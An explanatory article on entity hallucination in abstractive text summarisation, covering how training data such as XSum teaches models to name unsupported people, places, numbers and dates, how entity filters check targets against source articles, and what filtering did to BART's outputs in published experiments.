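# Filtering out training examples with unsupported entities to reduce entity hallucination in text generation

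## Why models learn to name things the input does not mention

Text generation programs condense news articles into a sentence, describe tables of figures in words, or summarise a patient's stay from hospital notes. Readers expect the names in the output to come from the input, but often some do not. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine-written news summary in which people in Italy and the Netherlands drink less coffee than people in the UK. The article reported a study of Italian and Dutch people and did not mention the UK. Nan and colleagues call this entity hallucination. An entity is a named person, place, organisation or event, and some studies also count dates and numbers.

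One cause is that the people who wrote the example summaries in the training data also named things the input does not mention, and the model learned to do the same. A simple rule, called an entity filter, might therefore help by removing such examples, or the offending sentences in them, before training starts.

### Training as imitation

Each example in a summarisation dataset pairs an input, such as an article, with a target, the summary that a person wrote for it. Researchers call this same summary the reference when they use it to grade a model's output. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset built from BBC news. In one XSum pair, the input is an article about a light aircraft that came down on a beach near Lisbon, and the target is a single sentence reporting that a man and a child died when the aircraft made an emergency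 landing on a beach in Portugal.

Developers usually start from a pretrained model such as BART, which has already learned general English by reconstructing damaged text, and continue its training on the pairs. This second stage is fine-tuning, and it normally follows the principle of maximum likelihood. Given the input $x$ and the part of the target written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss on one pair is

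$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the target's token at position $t$. Training adjusts the model to make this sum small across all pairs. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to whether the input supports the target. An unsupported name adds a term to the sum like any other word, and the model can shrink that term only by giving the name more probability.

An invented case shows where this leads. Suppose a dataset contains many reports of burglaries that do not give the location. In 20% of these pairs the target names a town anyway, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes those pairs from the other 80%. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to naming a town. The average loss from this one choice is

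$$-0.2\ln q - 0.8\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest at exactly $q = 0.2$, where it equals 0.50. A cautious model with $q = 0.01$ would have a loss of 0.93. A model that ruled towns out altogether would have an infinite loss, because the logarithm of zero has no lower bound. So the model with the lowest loss names a town a fifth of the time.

The journalist knew where the burglary happened and named the town. The model learns to name a town too, but it has to pick one without that information. Say that half of the towns in the training targets are Leeds, 30% are York and 20% are Hull. The model learns these proportions, since it has nothing better to go on. If it draws a town at random from them, it picks the right one with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. So 62% of the model's towns would be wrong even if every town in the training data were correct.

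The 20% figure holds only if the program samples its output from the model's probabilities. Most summarisers use beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial sentences at each step and returns the most probable complete one. In the burglary case, beam search would tend to omit the town. If 90% of the targets had named a town, it would tend to write Leeds every time.

Real summarisation models show signs of this kind of guessing. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, argue that a model unsure of the next word falls back on text that was frequent in training. On 500 annotated XSum examples, they measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. BART's entropy averaged 3.12 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported tokens. *Correction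 with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) reports a similar pattern, with an average probability of about 0.2 for the token that begins a hallucination and 0.5 to 0.6 for tokens outside hallucinations. These are averages, though, and uncertainty is a poor way to detect individual hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on four benchmarks and found that their link with hallucination was often weak and varied with the task and the model.

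Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, attribute the problem to the training loss. Because this loss has no upper limit, even a small share of bad targets can pull the whole model towards them. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs news text with headlines, and judged that 35% needed facts absent from the text. One headline placed a Microsoft release on a Thursday, though the text gave no day. They point out that a model that makes "Thursday" probable there must also produce unsupported dates elsewhere.

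### Where such targets come from

XSum contains unsupported names because of how Narayan and colleagues built it. BBC articles often open with a sentence, typically written by the article's author, that describes what the story is about. Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 archived articles from 2010 to 2017, took the opening sentence of each as the target, and kept the rest as the input. They used 204,045 of the pairs for training. They wanted summaries that a program could not produce by copying, and about 36% of the words in XSum's targets do not occur in the article, against 17% in comparable data from CNN and the Daily Mail.

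A journalist writes the opening and body of an article as one text. The opening gives a person's full name and office, and the body then uses only "Mr Goldsmith". When the opening is removed to serve as the summary, as in XSum, the first name may no longer appear in the input. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) found so many facts missing from the XSum articles that they put the opening sentence back before asking people to check summaries for errors.

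The targets in CNN/DailyMail, by contrast, are bullet-point highlights that editors wrote to go with a complete article. Nan and colleagues compared the two datasets and Newsroom, a collection of 1.3 million news summaries. They counted the entities in each target, leaving out dates and numbers, and looked for each one in the input. The table gives their results for the training data.

| Dataset | Entities per target | Found in the input | Share found |
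|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 2.08 | 1.64 | 79.0% |
| Newsroom | 2.08 | 1.88 | 90.6% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 4.36 | 4.21 | 96.5% |

About one in five names in XSum's target summaries has no match in the article. Missing first names cannot explain this, because the matching rule accepts part of a name. For example, "Zac Goldsmith" counts as supported if the article only says "Goldsmith".

Human readers judge the same data much more harshly. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three trained annotators mark unsupported words in the targets of 500 XSum articles. All three marked at least one word in 76.9% of the targets. This is compatible with the 79% in the table because the annotators counted any unsupported word, whether or not it belonged to a name, and one such word was enough to fail a whole summary. An entity check therefore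 catches only part of the unsupported content in XSum.

### Unsupported is not the same as untrue

An output is faithful if the input supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. An output can be factual without being faithful. In an example from *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021), an article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but the model's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. His office and first name are correct, but the article gives neither. Cao and colleagues judged about half of the unsupported entities in BART's XSum summaries to be true. A factual output can also contradict the input. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked what the document says is factual but unfaithful.

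Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add a true fact that its source does not mention. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are factual and improve the summary, and Cao and colleagues argue that some help the reader. For a hospital summary, one would want the stricter rule that allows no such additions. It is also hard to decide what the source supports. The sentences that Narayan and colleagues print from the aircraft article mention Lisbon but not Portugal, so "Portugal" is supported only if the reader may use some geography. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, made a separate category for such cases and labelled 2,044 summary sentences, some written by models as recent as GPT-5. On average, about 9% of the sentences needed outside knowledge to verify. Even leading models produced plain hallucinations in about 6% of sentences.

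Maynez and colleagues also distinguish extrinsic hallucinations, which add something absent from the input, from intrinsic ones, which misuse something in it. Their example is an article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, which names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One model called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. Another called Khan a former mayor, which is intrinsic. An entity filter targets errors like the wrong first name but does not directly address errors like the false description of Khan.

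Bang and colleagues have since redefined the terms. They call output extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic when the input fails to support it, so "Nigel" is intrinsic rather than extrinsic under their definitions. Agnimo and colleagues use the same definitions, while *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or the outside world. The older sense suits entity filters best because it separates what a filter can detect from what it cannot.

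Training data seem to explain extrinsic hallucinations better than intrinsic ones. In Maynez and colleagues' study, 73.1% of the human-written targets contained extrinsic hallucinations, as did 63% to 72% of the summaries from four models trained on such targets. Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in only 7.4% of the targets but in 17% to 20% of the models' summaries. One would expect this pattern if models learn from their targets to add information, but garble the input because of their own weaknesses. Cao and colleagues found more direct evidence that the added names come from the fine-tuning data. They trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail, then selected true but unsupported entities that the XSum model rated far more probable than the other model did. Each entity appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples and 0.77 times in the ten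 most similar CNN/DailyMail examples.

Still, a model can produce unsupported content more or less often than it appears in the training targets. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, studied chat systems that learn to reply from a snippet of background text. In one dataset, 62% of the human replies contained unsupported material. After fine-tuning on that dataset, GPT-2, an early language model, reached 81%, while a version with extra controls against unsupported content fell to 36%, largely by copying the snippet. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to error-free text will still make some errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This example involves recalling facts from memory, which is not a summariser's main job, but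 the result is a reason to expect clean data to reduce hallucination rather than eliminate it.

### How researchers measure it

Entity precision is the most direct measure. Write $h$ for the generated text, $s$ for the source (the input) and $N$ for a count of entities. Then

$$\text{entity precision} = \frac{N(h \cap s)}{N(h)}$$

The coffee summary names Italy, the Netherlands and the UK, and the article contains two of them, so it scores 2/3. The percentages in the table apply the same measure to the human target instead of $h$. The measure does not detect errors that use only names from the article, such as a match report that says the losing side won. A summary can also score 100% by naming one entity from the article and no others.

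Nan and colleagues also compare the output with the reference, $t$, to catch such omissions. Precision against the reference is $N(h \cap t)/N(h)$, and recall is $N(h \cap t)/N(t)$. If the reference for the coffee story named only Italy, the summary would have a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. These scores count an unsupported name as correct if the human-written reference also contains it.

ROUGE, the standard score for summaries since Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004), counts overlapping words and phrases between output and reference. ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. ROUGE misses small changes that reverse the meaning. Wang and colleagues give the example of adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". The two sentences share seven words, so their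 ROUGE-1 is 0.93. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) documents the same weakness in question answering, where methods for detecting hallucination looked far better under ROUGE than under measures closer to human judgement. Filtering can also lower ROUGE, because a model that stops adding unsupported names loses points wherever the reference contains one. A small drop after filtering therefore need not mean worse summaries.

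Entailment scores don't need a reference summary. A classifier estimates the probability that the summary follows from the input. In Maynez and colleagues' tests, this estimate correlated at 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the ROUGE scores. It doesn't measure whether the summary is useful, since a sentence copied from the article always follows from it. It is also unreliable on subtle errors. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that similar automatic checks do best where surface features such as word overlap are enough to identify the errors, and perform poorly elsewhere.

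Researchers test all the other measures against human ratings, but raters disagree with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Wang and colleagues' raters reached 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum. Raters also pass summaries that contain isolated errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models check summaries sentence by sentence and compared the results with people's verdicts on whole summaries. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts tracked the average result across sentences more closely than the worst result for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. In one benchmark, 40% of the summaries that people had passed as faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. A human reviewer checked 28 such sentences and confirmed that 22 were unsupported. XSum's summaries are only one sentence long,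 so raters can't average over sentences, but Zhang and colleagues found the same leniency towards unsupported claims within single sentences.

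## How a filter checks names, numbers and dates against the input

An entity filter keeps a training example only if every entity in the target has a match in the input. In other words, it demands an entity precision of 100% from the human-written targets. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the entities in the target.
2. Put each one into a standard form, for example by ignoring capital letters or by turning "£3.5m" into 3,500,000 pounds.
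3. Look for each one in the input.
4. If every entity has a match, keep the example. If not, either delete the sentence that contains the unmatched entity or discard the whole example.

Nan and colleagues delete the sentence that contains the unsupported entity, and they discard the whole example only when the target has no other sentence. On XSum, where each target is one sentence, deleting the sentence always means discarding the example. On longer targets, the two methods can leave very different amounts of data. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tried both. In CNN/DailyMail, which has 287,113 training pairs, deleting sentences left 285,160 pairs and discarding examples left 187,465. Cochrane, a dataset that pairs abstracts of medical reviews with plain-language summaries, has 3,568 training pairs. Deleting sentences left 3,479 of them, and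 discarding examples left 245. Some Cochrane targets include a sentence on how recent the evidence is, with a date that the abstract does not give. Deleting only that sentence keeps the rest of the summary. However, deleting a sentence can leave a pronoun such as "She" in the next sentence with nobody to refer to.

A researcher can also repair the target. *FactPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) shortens "Mikel Arteta" to "Arteta" if the article has only the surname. If the article has no part of the name, the method removes the name and the words that depend on it. This keeps every example, but the cuts can damage the target. In one case, "Call 911 if you think you are in danger" became "Call if you think you are in danger".

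### Finding the entities

Researchers usually find entities with a tagger, a program for named entity recognition. The tagger learns from text in which people have marked names and their types, such as person or organisation, and then labels new text. It uses context, so it can label "Washington" as a person in one sentence and a place in another.

Nan and colleagues use the tagger in spaCy, a free software library, and keep seven of its entity types: people, organisations, countries and cities, other locations, buildings and similar structures, events, and national, religious or political groups. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses a tagger only for names, and finds dates and numbers with regular expressions, which are fixed patterns of characters such as four digits in a row.

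If the tagger misses an unsupported name in the target, the filter never checks that name and the example stays in the training data. If it marks an ordinary word as an entity, the filter may discard a good example. Flores and Cohan found that medical taggers marked words such as "disease" and "operation", which they had to exclude by hand. Wan and Bansal's program cut "daily" from "Change your daily routine", evidently because spaCy treats "daily" as a time expression.

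Mislabeling an entity's type causes errors only if the rule uses types. Wan and Bansal at first required a name to have the same type in the target and in the article, but dropped this requirement because it flagged correct names. They still compare the target's entities with those that spaCy finds in the article, so they wrongly flag a name if spaCy finds it in the target but misses it in the article. Nan and colleagues avoid this problem by searching the article's full text.

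Nan and colleagues checked ten XSum targets by hand and found no errors in the tagging or the matching. But ten targets contain only about 20 names, so the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

### Matching names

Nan and colleagues accept a name if at least one of its words, other than fillers such as "the", occurs in the article. "Obama" in the article supports "Barack Obama" in the target, and "Harvard" supports "Harvard University". This keeps the filter from wrongly rejecting full names in XSum when the article lacks the first name.

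The same tolerance lets wrong names through. "Bank of England" would pass in an article that mentions any bank, and "Manchester United" would pass in one about Manchester Airport. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues show summaries from their models that give the footballer Luke Leahy's first name as Paddy, Liam, Declan or Conor. All four versions would pass the any-word rule because the article contains his surname.

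Wan and Bansal's rule is much stricter, since it requires the article to contain an entity with exactly the same string. It flagged 152,716 of XSum's 204,045 training targets (75%). In 54,036 of those, or about a third, the article contained a shorter form of at least one flagged entity, as with Arteta. The any-word rule would probably have cleared those entities.

Neither rule can match "UK" with "United Kingdom", because they share no words. The filter can instead use a list that assigns the same code to every name for a thing, and compare the codes. It can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that phrases with similar uses get similar lists, and accept any pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. These methods matter most in medicine, where "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. Embeddings are risky for place names. Writers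 use "Leeds" and "York" in similar contexts, so the filter may accept one as a match for the other.

A newer approach uses a large language model to identify passages the source does not support, without tagging or matching. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) used GPT-4o this way to sort summaries from four smaller models into good and bad training examples. Such a check can also catch false statements about people the article names. But when Flores and Cohan tried the older GPT-4, it did not detect that the dates in Cochrane's targets were missing from the abstracts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this failure may no longer occur.

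### Numbers and dates

Nan and colleagues leave out dates, times and numbers because the same value can be written in so many ways. "£3.5m", "3.5 million pounds" and "£3,500,000" are equal, but no two match as strings. A program can handle this case fairly easily by removing the commas, multiplying by a million where it finds "m" or "million", identifying the currency and comparing the results.

*NumHG* (2023), a dataset of news articles whose headlines each contain one number, indicates how much such conversion would help. Annotators recorded how each headline's number follows from the article. The headline copies the number in 65% of cases. The article writes it in words in another 17% and uses a different notation in 8%. A program that handled all these forms could match about 91% of the numbers, whereas exact matching would wrongly flag up to 35%.

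The remaining 9% need rounding, subtraction or other arithmetic, but a filter that is more tolerant soon accepts wrong values too. If it allowed values to differ by 5%, it would accept 1950 as a match for 2026. If it allowed sums and differences, an article with 20 numbers would offer 190 pairs and up to 380 more values, some of which would match a wrong number by chance. Small numbers are a problem even without arithmetic, because a word like "two" occurs in so many articles that finding it is very weak evidence that the input supports the output.

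In XSum, the article often does not contain the target's number in any obvious form. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, count dates and times as quantities and found that 55% of XSum's examples have at least one quantity in the target. In the test set, fewer than 16% of the targets have a quantity that also appears in the article. If the 55% figure holds for the test set too, fewer than three in ten of the targets with a quantity share one with their article. *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales* (2025) reports a consistent result. Its system, designed to generate headlines with accurate numbers, got the numbers right 77% of the time on NumHG but only 39% of the time on XSum.

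Dates are also difficult to check because expressions such as "Tuesday" and "last year" have no fixed value. To compare them with a calendar date, a program needs the article's publication date. Tools such as HeidelTime and SUTime convert them using hand-written rules. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) takes the same approach to medical instructions, turning "within five weeks" into a date by counting from the day of the patient's visit. It uses fixed rules for the arithmetic partly because a person can then trace a wrong date to its cause.

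These tools often make mistakes. *Automatic Rule Generation for Time Expression Normalization* (2021) tested them on three collections of text in which people had already marked the time expressions. HeidelTime gave the right value for 66% to 76% of the expressions, and SUTime for 70% to 89%. A filter has to convert one expression from the target and one from the input, so if the errors were independent, it would get both right in 44% to 79% of cases.

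### One example under two rules

Take an invented article from 2026:

> The council has approved 1,200 homes on a former airfield. Ms Patel, who chairs the planning committee, said a £3.5m link road would open next year.

Its target is:

> A £3.5 million road in Leeds will open in 2027, says Anita Patel.

The lenient rule in the table comes from Nan and colleagues. It checks only names and accepts a match on any word of a name. The strict rule also checks numbers and dates, requires the full string to match, and does no conversion.

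| Entity in the target | Lenient rule | Strict rule | What the article supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anita Patel | Match ("Patel") | No match | The person, but not her first name |
| Leeds | No match | No match | Nothing |
| 2027 | No check | No match | The year, as "next year" |
| £3.5 million | No check | No match | The sum, as "£3.5m" |

Both rules reject this example, and Leeds justifies the rejection. If the journalist had left out "in Leeds", the lenient rule would keep the example, but the strict rule would still discard it. The strict rule would be wrong to flag the year and the sum, and whether it should flag "Anita" is a matter of judgement.

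The lenient rule has the opposite weakness, because it would also keep a target that wrongly gave the councillor's name as Sanjay Patel, the opening year as 2035 or the cost as £9 million.

Some false targets pass both rules. "Ms Patel has bought 1,200 homes for £3.5m" contains only entities that appear verbatim in the article, but the article doesn't make that claim. Cao and colleagues give a real example from BART. The article was about a man from Swansea who had been missing since a collapse, and BART's summary wrongly placed the collapse at the "Swansea Bay Power Station". Among 2,838 entities in BART's XSum summaries, they found 55 misused in this way and 862 that the articles did not support at all.

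Cao and colleagues also tested how often a simple search of the article agrees with people's judgements about whether the article supports an entity. The two agreed 93% of the time, but this figure excludes misused entities. A search would normally accept those, so including them would lower the agreement to about 91%.

### Checking a number in its context

Zhao and colleagues built a system called HERMAN to check whether a quantity plays the same role in the summary as in the article. In one of their examples, the article reports that insurance tax will rise from 6% to 9.5%, but a machine-written summary states that premiums will rise by 9.5%. A search for "9.5%" would miss this error because the figure appears in the article. Another article covers a volcanic eruption and mentions that an earlier one, in 2014, killed more than a dozen people, but the summary states that the new eruption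 killed at least 11.

HERMAN is trained on correct and incorrect summaries. Zhao and colleagues used XSum's own targets as the correct ones. They made the incorrect ones by copying each target and replacing its quantities with others of the same type from the same article, such as one date with another. Every wrong quantity therefore appears somewhere in the article, so HERMAN cannot detect it just by checking whether it is there. A neural network takes the article and the summary as input and labels each quantity, and the summary as a whole, as verified or unverified. On a test set with equal numbers of original and altered summaries, the label for the whole summary was correct 80% of the time.

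A flaw in the training data may limit HERMAN's performance. Most of XSum's original quantities do not appear in the article, while the replacements always do, so a model could learn to treat a quantity's absence from the article as a sign that it is correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that XSum's unsupported targets limit their approach.

HERMAN works on the output of a trained summariser rather than filtering the training data. The summariser produces several candidate summaries by beam search, and HERMAN scores each one and selects the highest-scoring. To test whether this helped, Zhao and colleagues showed three volunteers 37 pairs of summaries, each containing the summariser's original choice and HERMAN's. The summaries in a pair differed in little more than one quantity. All three volunteers agreed on the more faithful summary in 19 pairs, and in 12 of these it was HERMAN's. A fair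 coin tossed 19 times would give a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that HERMAN helps.

In 21 comparisons, at least two volunteers thought both summaries were equally unfaithful. Re-ranking can't help when every candidate contains a wrong number, which is a reason to deal with the problem in the training data instead. A system like HERMAN could be used as a filter, but at its level of accuracy it would throw away roughly a fifth of the good examples.

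### Why the filters remove such different shares of XSum

Several groups have applied an entity check to XSum's roughly 204,000 training pairs, with very different results.

| Study | Entities checked | What counts as a match | Share of pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues | Names | Any word of the name is in the article | 34% |
| Flores and Cohan | Names, dates, numbers | The entity is in the article | 46% |
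| Narayan, Zhao and colleagues | Names, dates, numbers | The entity is in the article | 69% |
| Wan and Bansal | Names, dates, numbers | The article has an entity with the same string | 75% |
| Cao and colleagues | Names, dates, numbers | The entity is in the article | About 75% |

Nan and colleagues filtered their data from 203,540 pairs down to 135,155, and Narayan, Zhao and colleagues filtered theirs from about 204,000 to 62,700. Cao and colleagues kept the pairs that failed and sorted the data into about 150,000 suspect pairs and 50,000 clean ones so that they could train models on mixtures of the two.

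Part of the gap comes from the number of entities that each filter checks, because a single failure is enough to reject a target. If each entity has a match with probability $p$, independently of the others, a target with $n$ entities survives with probability $p^n$. With Nan and colleagues' figures for XSum, a 79% match rate and 2.08 names per target, the formula gives

$$0.79^{2.08} \approx 0.61$$

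so about 39% of targets should fail, not far from the 34% that did. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues also count dates and numbers, which raises the average to 2.81 entities per target. With the same $p$, the share of failures would rise to 48%.

The value of $p$ would have to fall from 79% to about 66% to give their actual figure of 69%. $p$ could be lower because their filter may reject "Anita Patel" where the article has only "Patel", and because numbers and dates seem to match less often than names do. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues describe the matching only briefly, so it is hard to tell how much each reason contributes.

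Flores and Cohan's result, 46%, is close to the 48% that the formula gives for extra entities alone. However, 83 of the first 100 targets in XSum's test set failed their entity check, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that removed fewer than half of the training pairs.

The filters also differ in what they count as a date. The regular expressions of Narayan, Zhao and colleagues found 777 dates in about 11,300 XSum targets, so at most 7% of those targets contain one. Zhao and colleagues, who used spaCy, found a date in 29% of targets, probably because spaCy counts expressions such as "Tuesday" and "last year". These are also the hardest to match. Wan and Bansal used spaCy too, which may be why their rule flagged more targets than that of Narayan, Zhao and colleagues. Cao and colleagues' split is almost the same size as Wan and Bansal's, which suggests that they too required a near-exact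 match.

A figure of 75% is close to the 76.9% of targets that human annotators faulted, but the two totals could be almost equal even if the strict filter discarded many good examples and kept many bad ones. The annotators did not look only at entities, and they would not have objected to "£3.5 million" where the article has "£3.5m".

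## Three news datasets filtered by named entities

Nan and colleagues proposed the entity filter as a standalone remedy and tested it on Newsroom, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. For each dataset, they fine-tuned BART-large separately on the original and filtered training data. They ran each training five times and averaged the scores, so readers can compare the filter's effect with the ordinary variation between runs.

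They used the lenient rule from the previous section, which checks only names, and cut single sentences from longer targets.

| Dataset | Examples before | Examples after | Share removed | Sentences per target before | Sentences per target after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 922,500 | 855,975 | 7.2% | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 287,112 | 286,791 | 0.1% | 3.90 | 3.77 |
| XSum | 203,540 | 135,155 | 33.6% | 1 | 1 |

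CNN/DailyMail lost only 321 examples, but its average target became shorter. Multiplying the number of examples by the average number of sentences per target gives a loss of roughly 38,000 sentences, about 3% of the total. In Newsroom, the average target became slightly longer because most of the deleted sentences were the only ones in their targets, so deleting them removed the whole example.

Nan and colleagues probably removed website boilerplate, such as invitations to share a story on Facebook, from both the filtered and unfiltered data, because their unfiltered datasets are smaller than the published ones. Their unfiltered XSum has 203,540 training pairs, compared with 204,045 in the published dataset, and their unfiltered Newsroom has 1.12 million examples in total, compared with 1.3 million in the full collection. However, in the published code, Amazon Science's *Improving Factual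 Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, the setting that turns on the entity filter also removes boilerplate. If the "original" data still had this text, some of the benefit could come from removing it.

### Fewer unsupported names, and slightly fewer supported ones

The table gives the main scores, in percent. The entity scores pool all the names in the test set.

| Dataset | Training data | Entity precision | Precision against reference | Recall against reference | ROUGE-1 |
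|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | Original | 97.0 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 47.7 |
| Newsroom | Filtered | 98.0 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 47.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Original | 99.4 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 43.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Filtered | 99.9 | 66.6 | 74.9 | 43.4 |
| XSum | Original | 93.6 | 73.3 | 80.3 | 45.6 |
| XSum | Filtered | 98.2 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 45.4 |

On XSum, filtering reduced the share of generated names with no match in the article from 6.4% to 1.8%. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.2 points, so chance can't explain the drop. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller because the unfiltered models produced fewer unmatched names to begin with, only 0.6% on CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-1 on XSum fell by only 0.2 points, although the model had trained on a third fewer examples.

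Like BART, Google's summariser PEGASUS had a high rate of unsupported names on XSum. Nan and colleagues tested a public version trained on unfiltered XSum and measured an entity precision of 93.1%.

Nan and colleagues write that filtering generally improves recall as well, but in their own results recall fell on all three datasets. The fall on CNN/DailyMail is within the variation between runs, and the other two are larger than that. To see what the model stopped naming, note that precision and recall against the reference have the same numerator. Dividing one by the other therefore gives the number of names in the outputs for each name in the references:

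$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{N(h \cap t)/N(t)}{N(h \cap t)/N(h)} = \frac{N(h)}{N(t)}$$

On XSum, this ratio is about 1.10 (0.803/0.733) before filtering and about 1.03 (0.796/0.773) after. Entity precision then gives the number of names that are not in the article. The next table combines these figures for every 100 names in the references.

| Names in the model's summaries | Original data | Filtered data |
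|---|---|---|
| In the reference and the article | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| In the article only | 22.2 | 21.5 |
| Not in the article | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Total | 109.5 | 103.0 |

The filtered model uses about 6% fewer names, mostly because it uses 5.1 fewer unsupported ones. It also omits 0.7 more of the names that the journalist included, a small loss by comparison. The model could have found these names in the article, because Nan and colleagues had removed every test example whose reference failed the filter.

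### Two summaries before and after

Nan and colleagues print some XSum outputs from each model, including the summary that compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK. The model trained on filtered data wrote instead that the desire for coffee may be in our DNA. This version drops the UK, but also Italy and the Netherlands, which the article did mention. It is still a reasonable summary, since the journalist's own sentence reports the discovery of a gene that curbs coffee drinking and names no country either. Because the new summary contains no names, it adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of entity precision. A model can therefore raise its score by leaving out all the names in a sentence, including correct ones.

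In another example, the unfiltered model wrote that a cathedral in Surrey would be restored after an appeal raised more than £5m. Nan and colleagues count "Surrey" as a hallucination because the article, the BBC's *Guildford Cathedral raises 90% of £7m repairs target*, doesn't mention it. But Guildford Cathedral is in Surrey, and Country Life's *Donate to help Guildford Cathedral* calls it a "much-loved Surrey landmark". Adding "Surrey" was therefore unfaithful to the article but correct, and training on filtered data taught the model to leave out a true and useful detail.

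The replacement is arguably worse. It omits the news that most of the money had come in, and it describes a £7m project to save the cathedral from demolition, whereas the journalist described the threat as closure in the opening sentence. The filter and entity precision can't detect this change because "closure" and "demolition" aren't names.

### Training the model to choose the right names

Filtering teaches a model which names to avoid but gives it no extra help choosing among the dozens that a news article may contain. Nan and colleagues tried two additional methods to help with this choice, both using the filtered data.

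The first is a classification task. They call a name summary-worthy if it appears in both the article and the target. While BART learns to write the summary, a small extra layer learns to label each token of the article as the beginning of a summary-worthy name, the inside of one, or neither. Training then minimises the sum

$$L = L_{\text{summary}} + \alpha L_{\text{labels}}$$

where $L_{\text{summary}}$ is the usual loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new task. They chose $\alpha$ by ROUGE on the validation data, which gave 0.15 for XSum and 0.3 for the other two datasets.

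The second addition, called JAENS, changes the target so that the model first writes a list of the summary-worthy names, then a separator, then the summary. Since each new word depends on everything the model has written so far, the list can guide the summary. A program then deletes the list from the output.

| Dataset | Method | Entity precision | F1 against reference | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
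| Newsroom | Filter only | 98.0 | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| Newsroom | Filter and classification | 98.0 | 65.9 | 47.7 |
| Newsroom | Filter and JAENS | 98.3 | 67.0 | 46.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Filter only | 99.9 | 70.5 | 43.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Filter and classification | 99.9 | 71.3 | 43.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Filter and JAENS | 99.9 | 72.2 | 42.4 |
| XSum | Filter only | 98.2 | 78.4 | 45.4 |
| XSum | Filter and classification | 98.2 | 78.9 | 45.3 |
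| XSum | Filter and JAENS | 99.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 |

F1 combines precision and recall against the reference, and is high only if both are high. Classification raised it by less than a point on each dataset and barely lowered ROUGE. JAENS raised F1 more on Newsroom and CNN/DailyMail. On XSum it brought entity precision to 99.0%, but ROUGE-1 dropped by two points, ten times the drop from filtering. Nan and colleagues suspect that having to write the list of entities as well as the summary makes generation harder.

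They don't report results for either method on unfiltered data, so it is unclear whether the methods would reduce hallucination by themselves or only after filtering removes the unsupported names from the targets.

### Scoring a filter with its own rule

Nan and colleagues also filtered the test data, which cut XSum's test set from 11,299 articles to 7,574. They did this because a model would otherwise get credit for repeating a reference's unsupported names. This is a good reason to filter when measuring precision and recall against the reference. But entity precision compares the output only with the article, so they could have measured it on all 11,299.

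Excluding these 3,725 articles probably makes both models look better than they are. In each one, the journalist's reference summary contains a name that the rest of the text lacks, and a model may be especially likely to add such a name there too. Someone summarising a new article has no reference, so they can't exclude the difficult cases.

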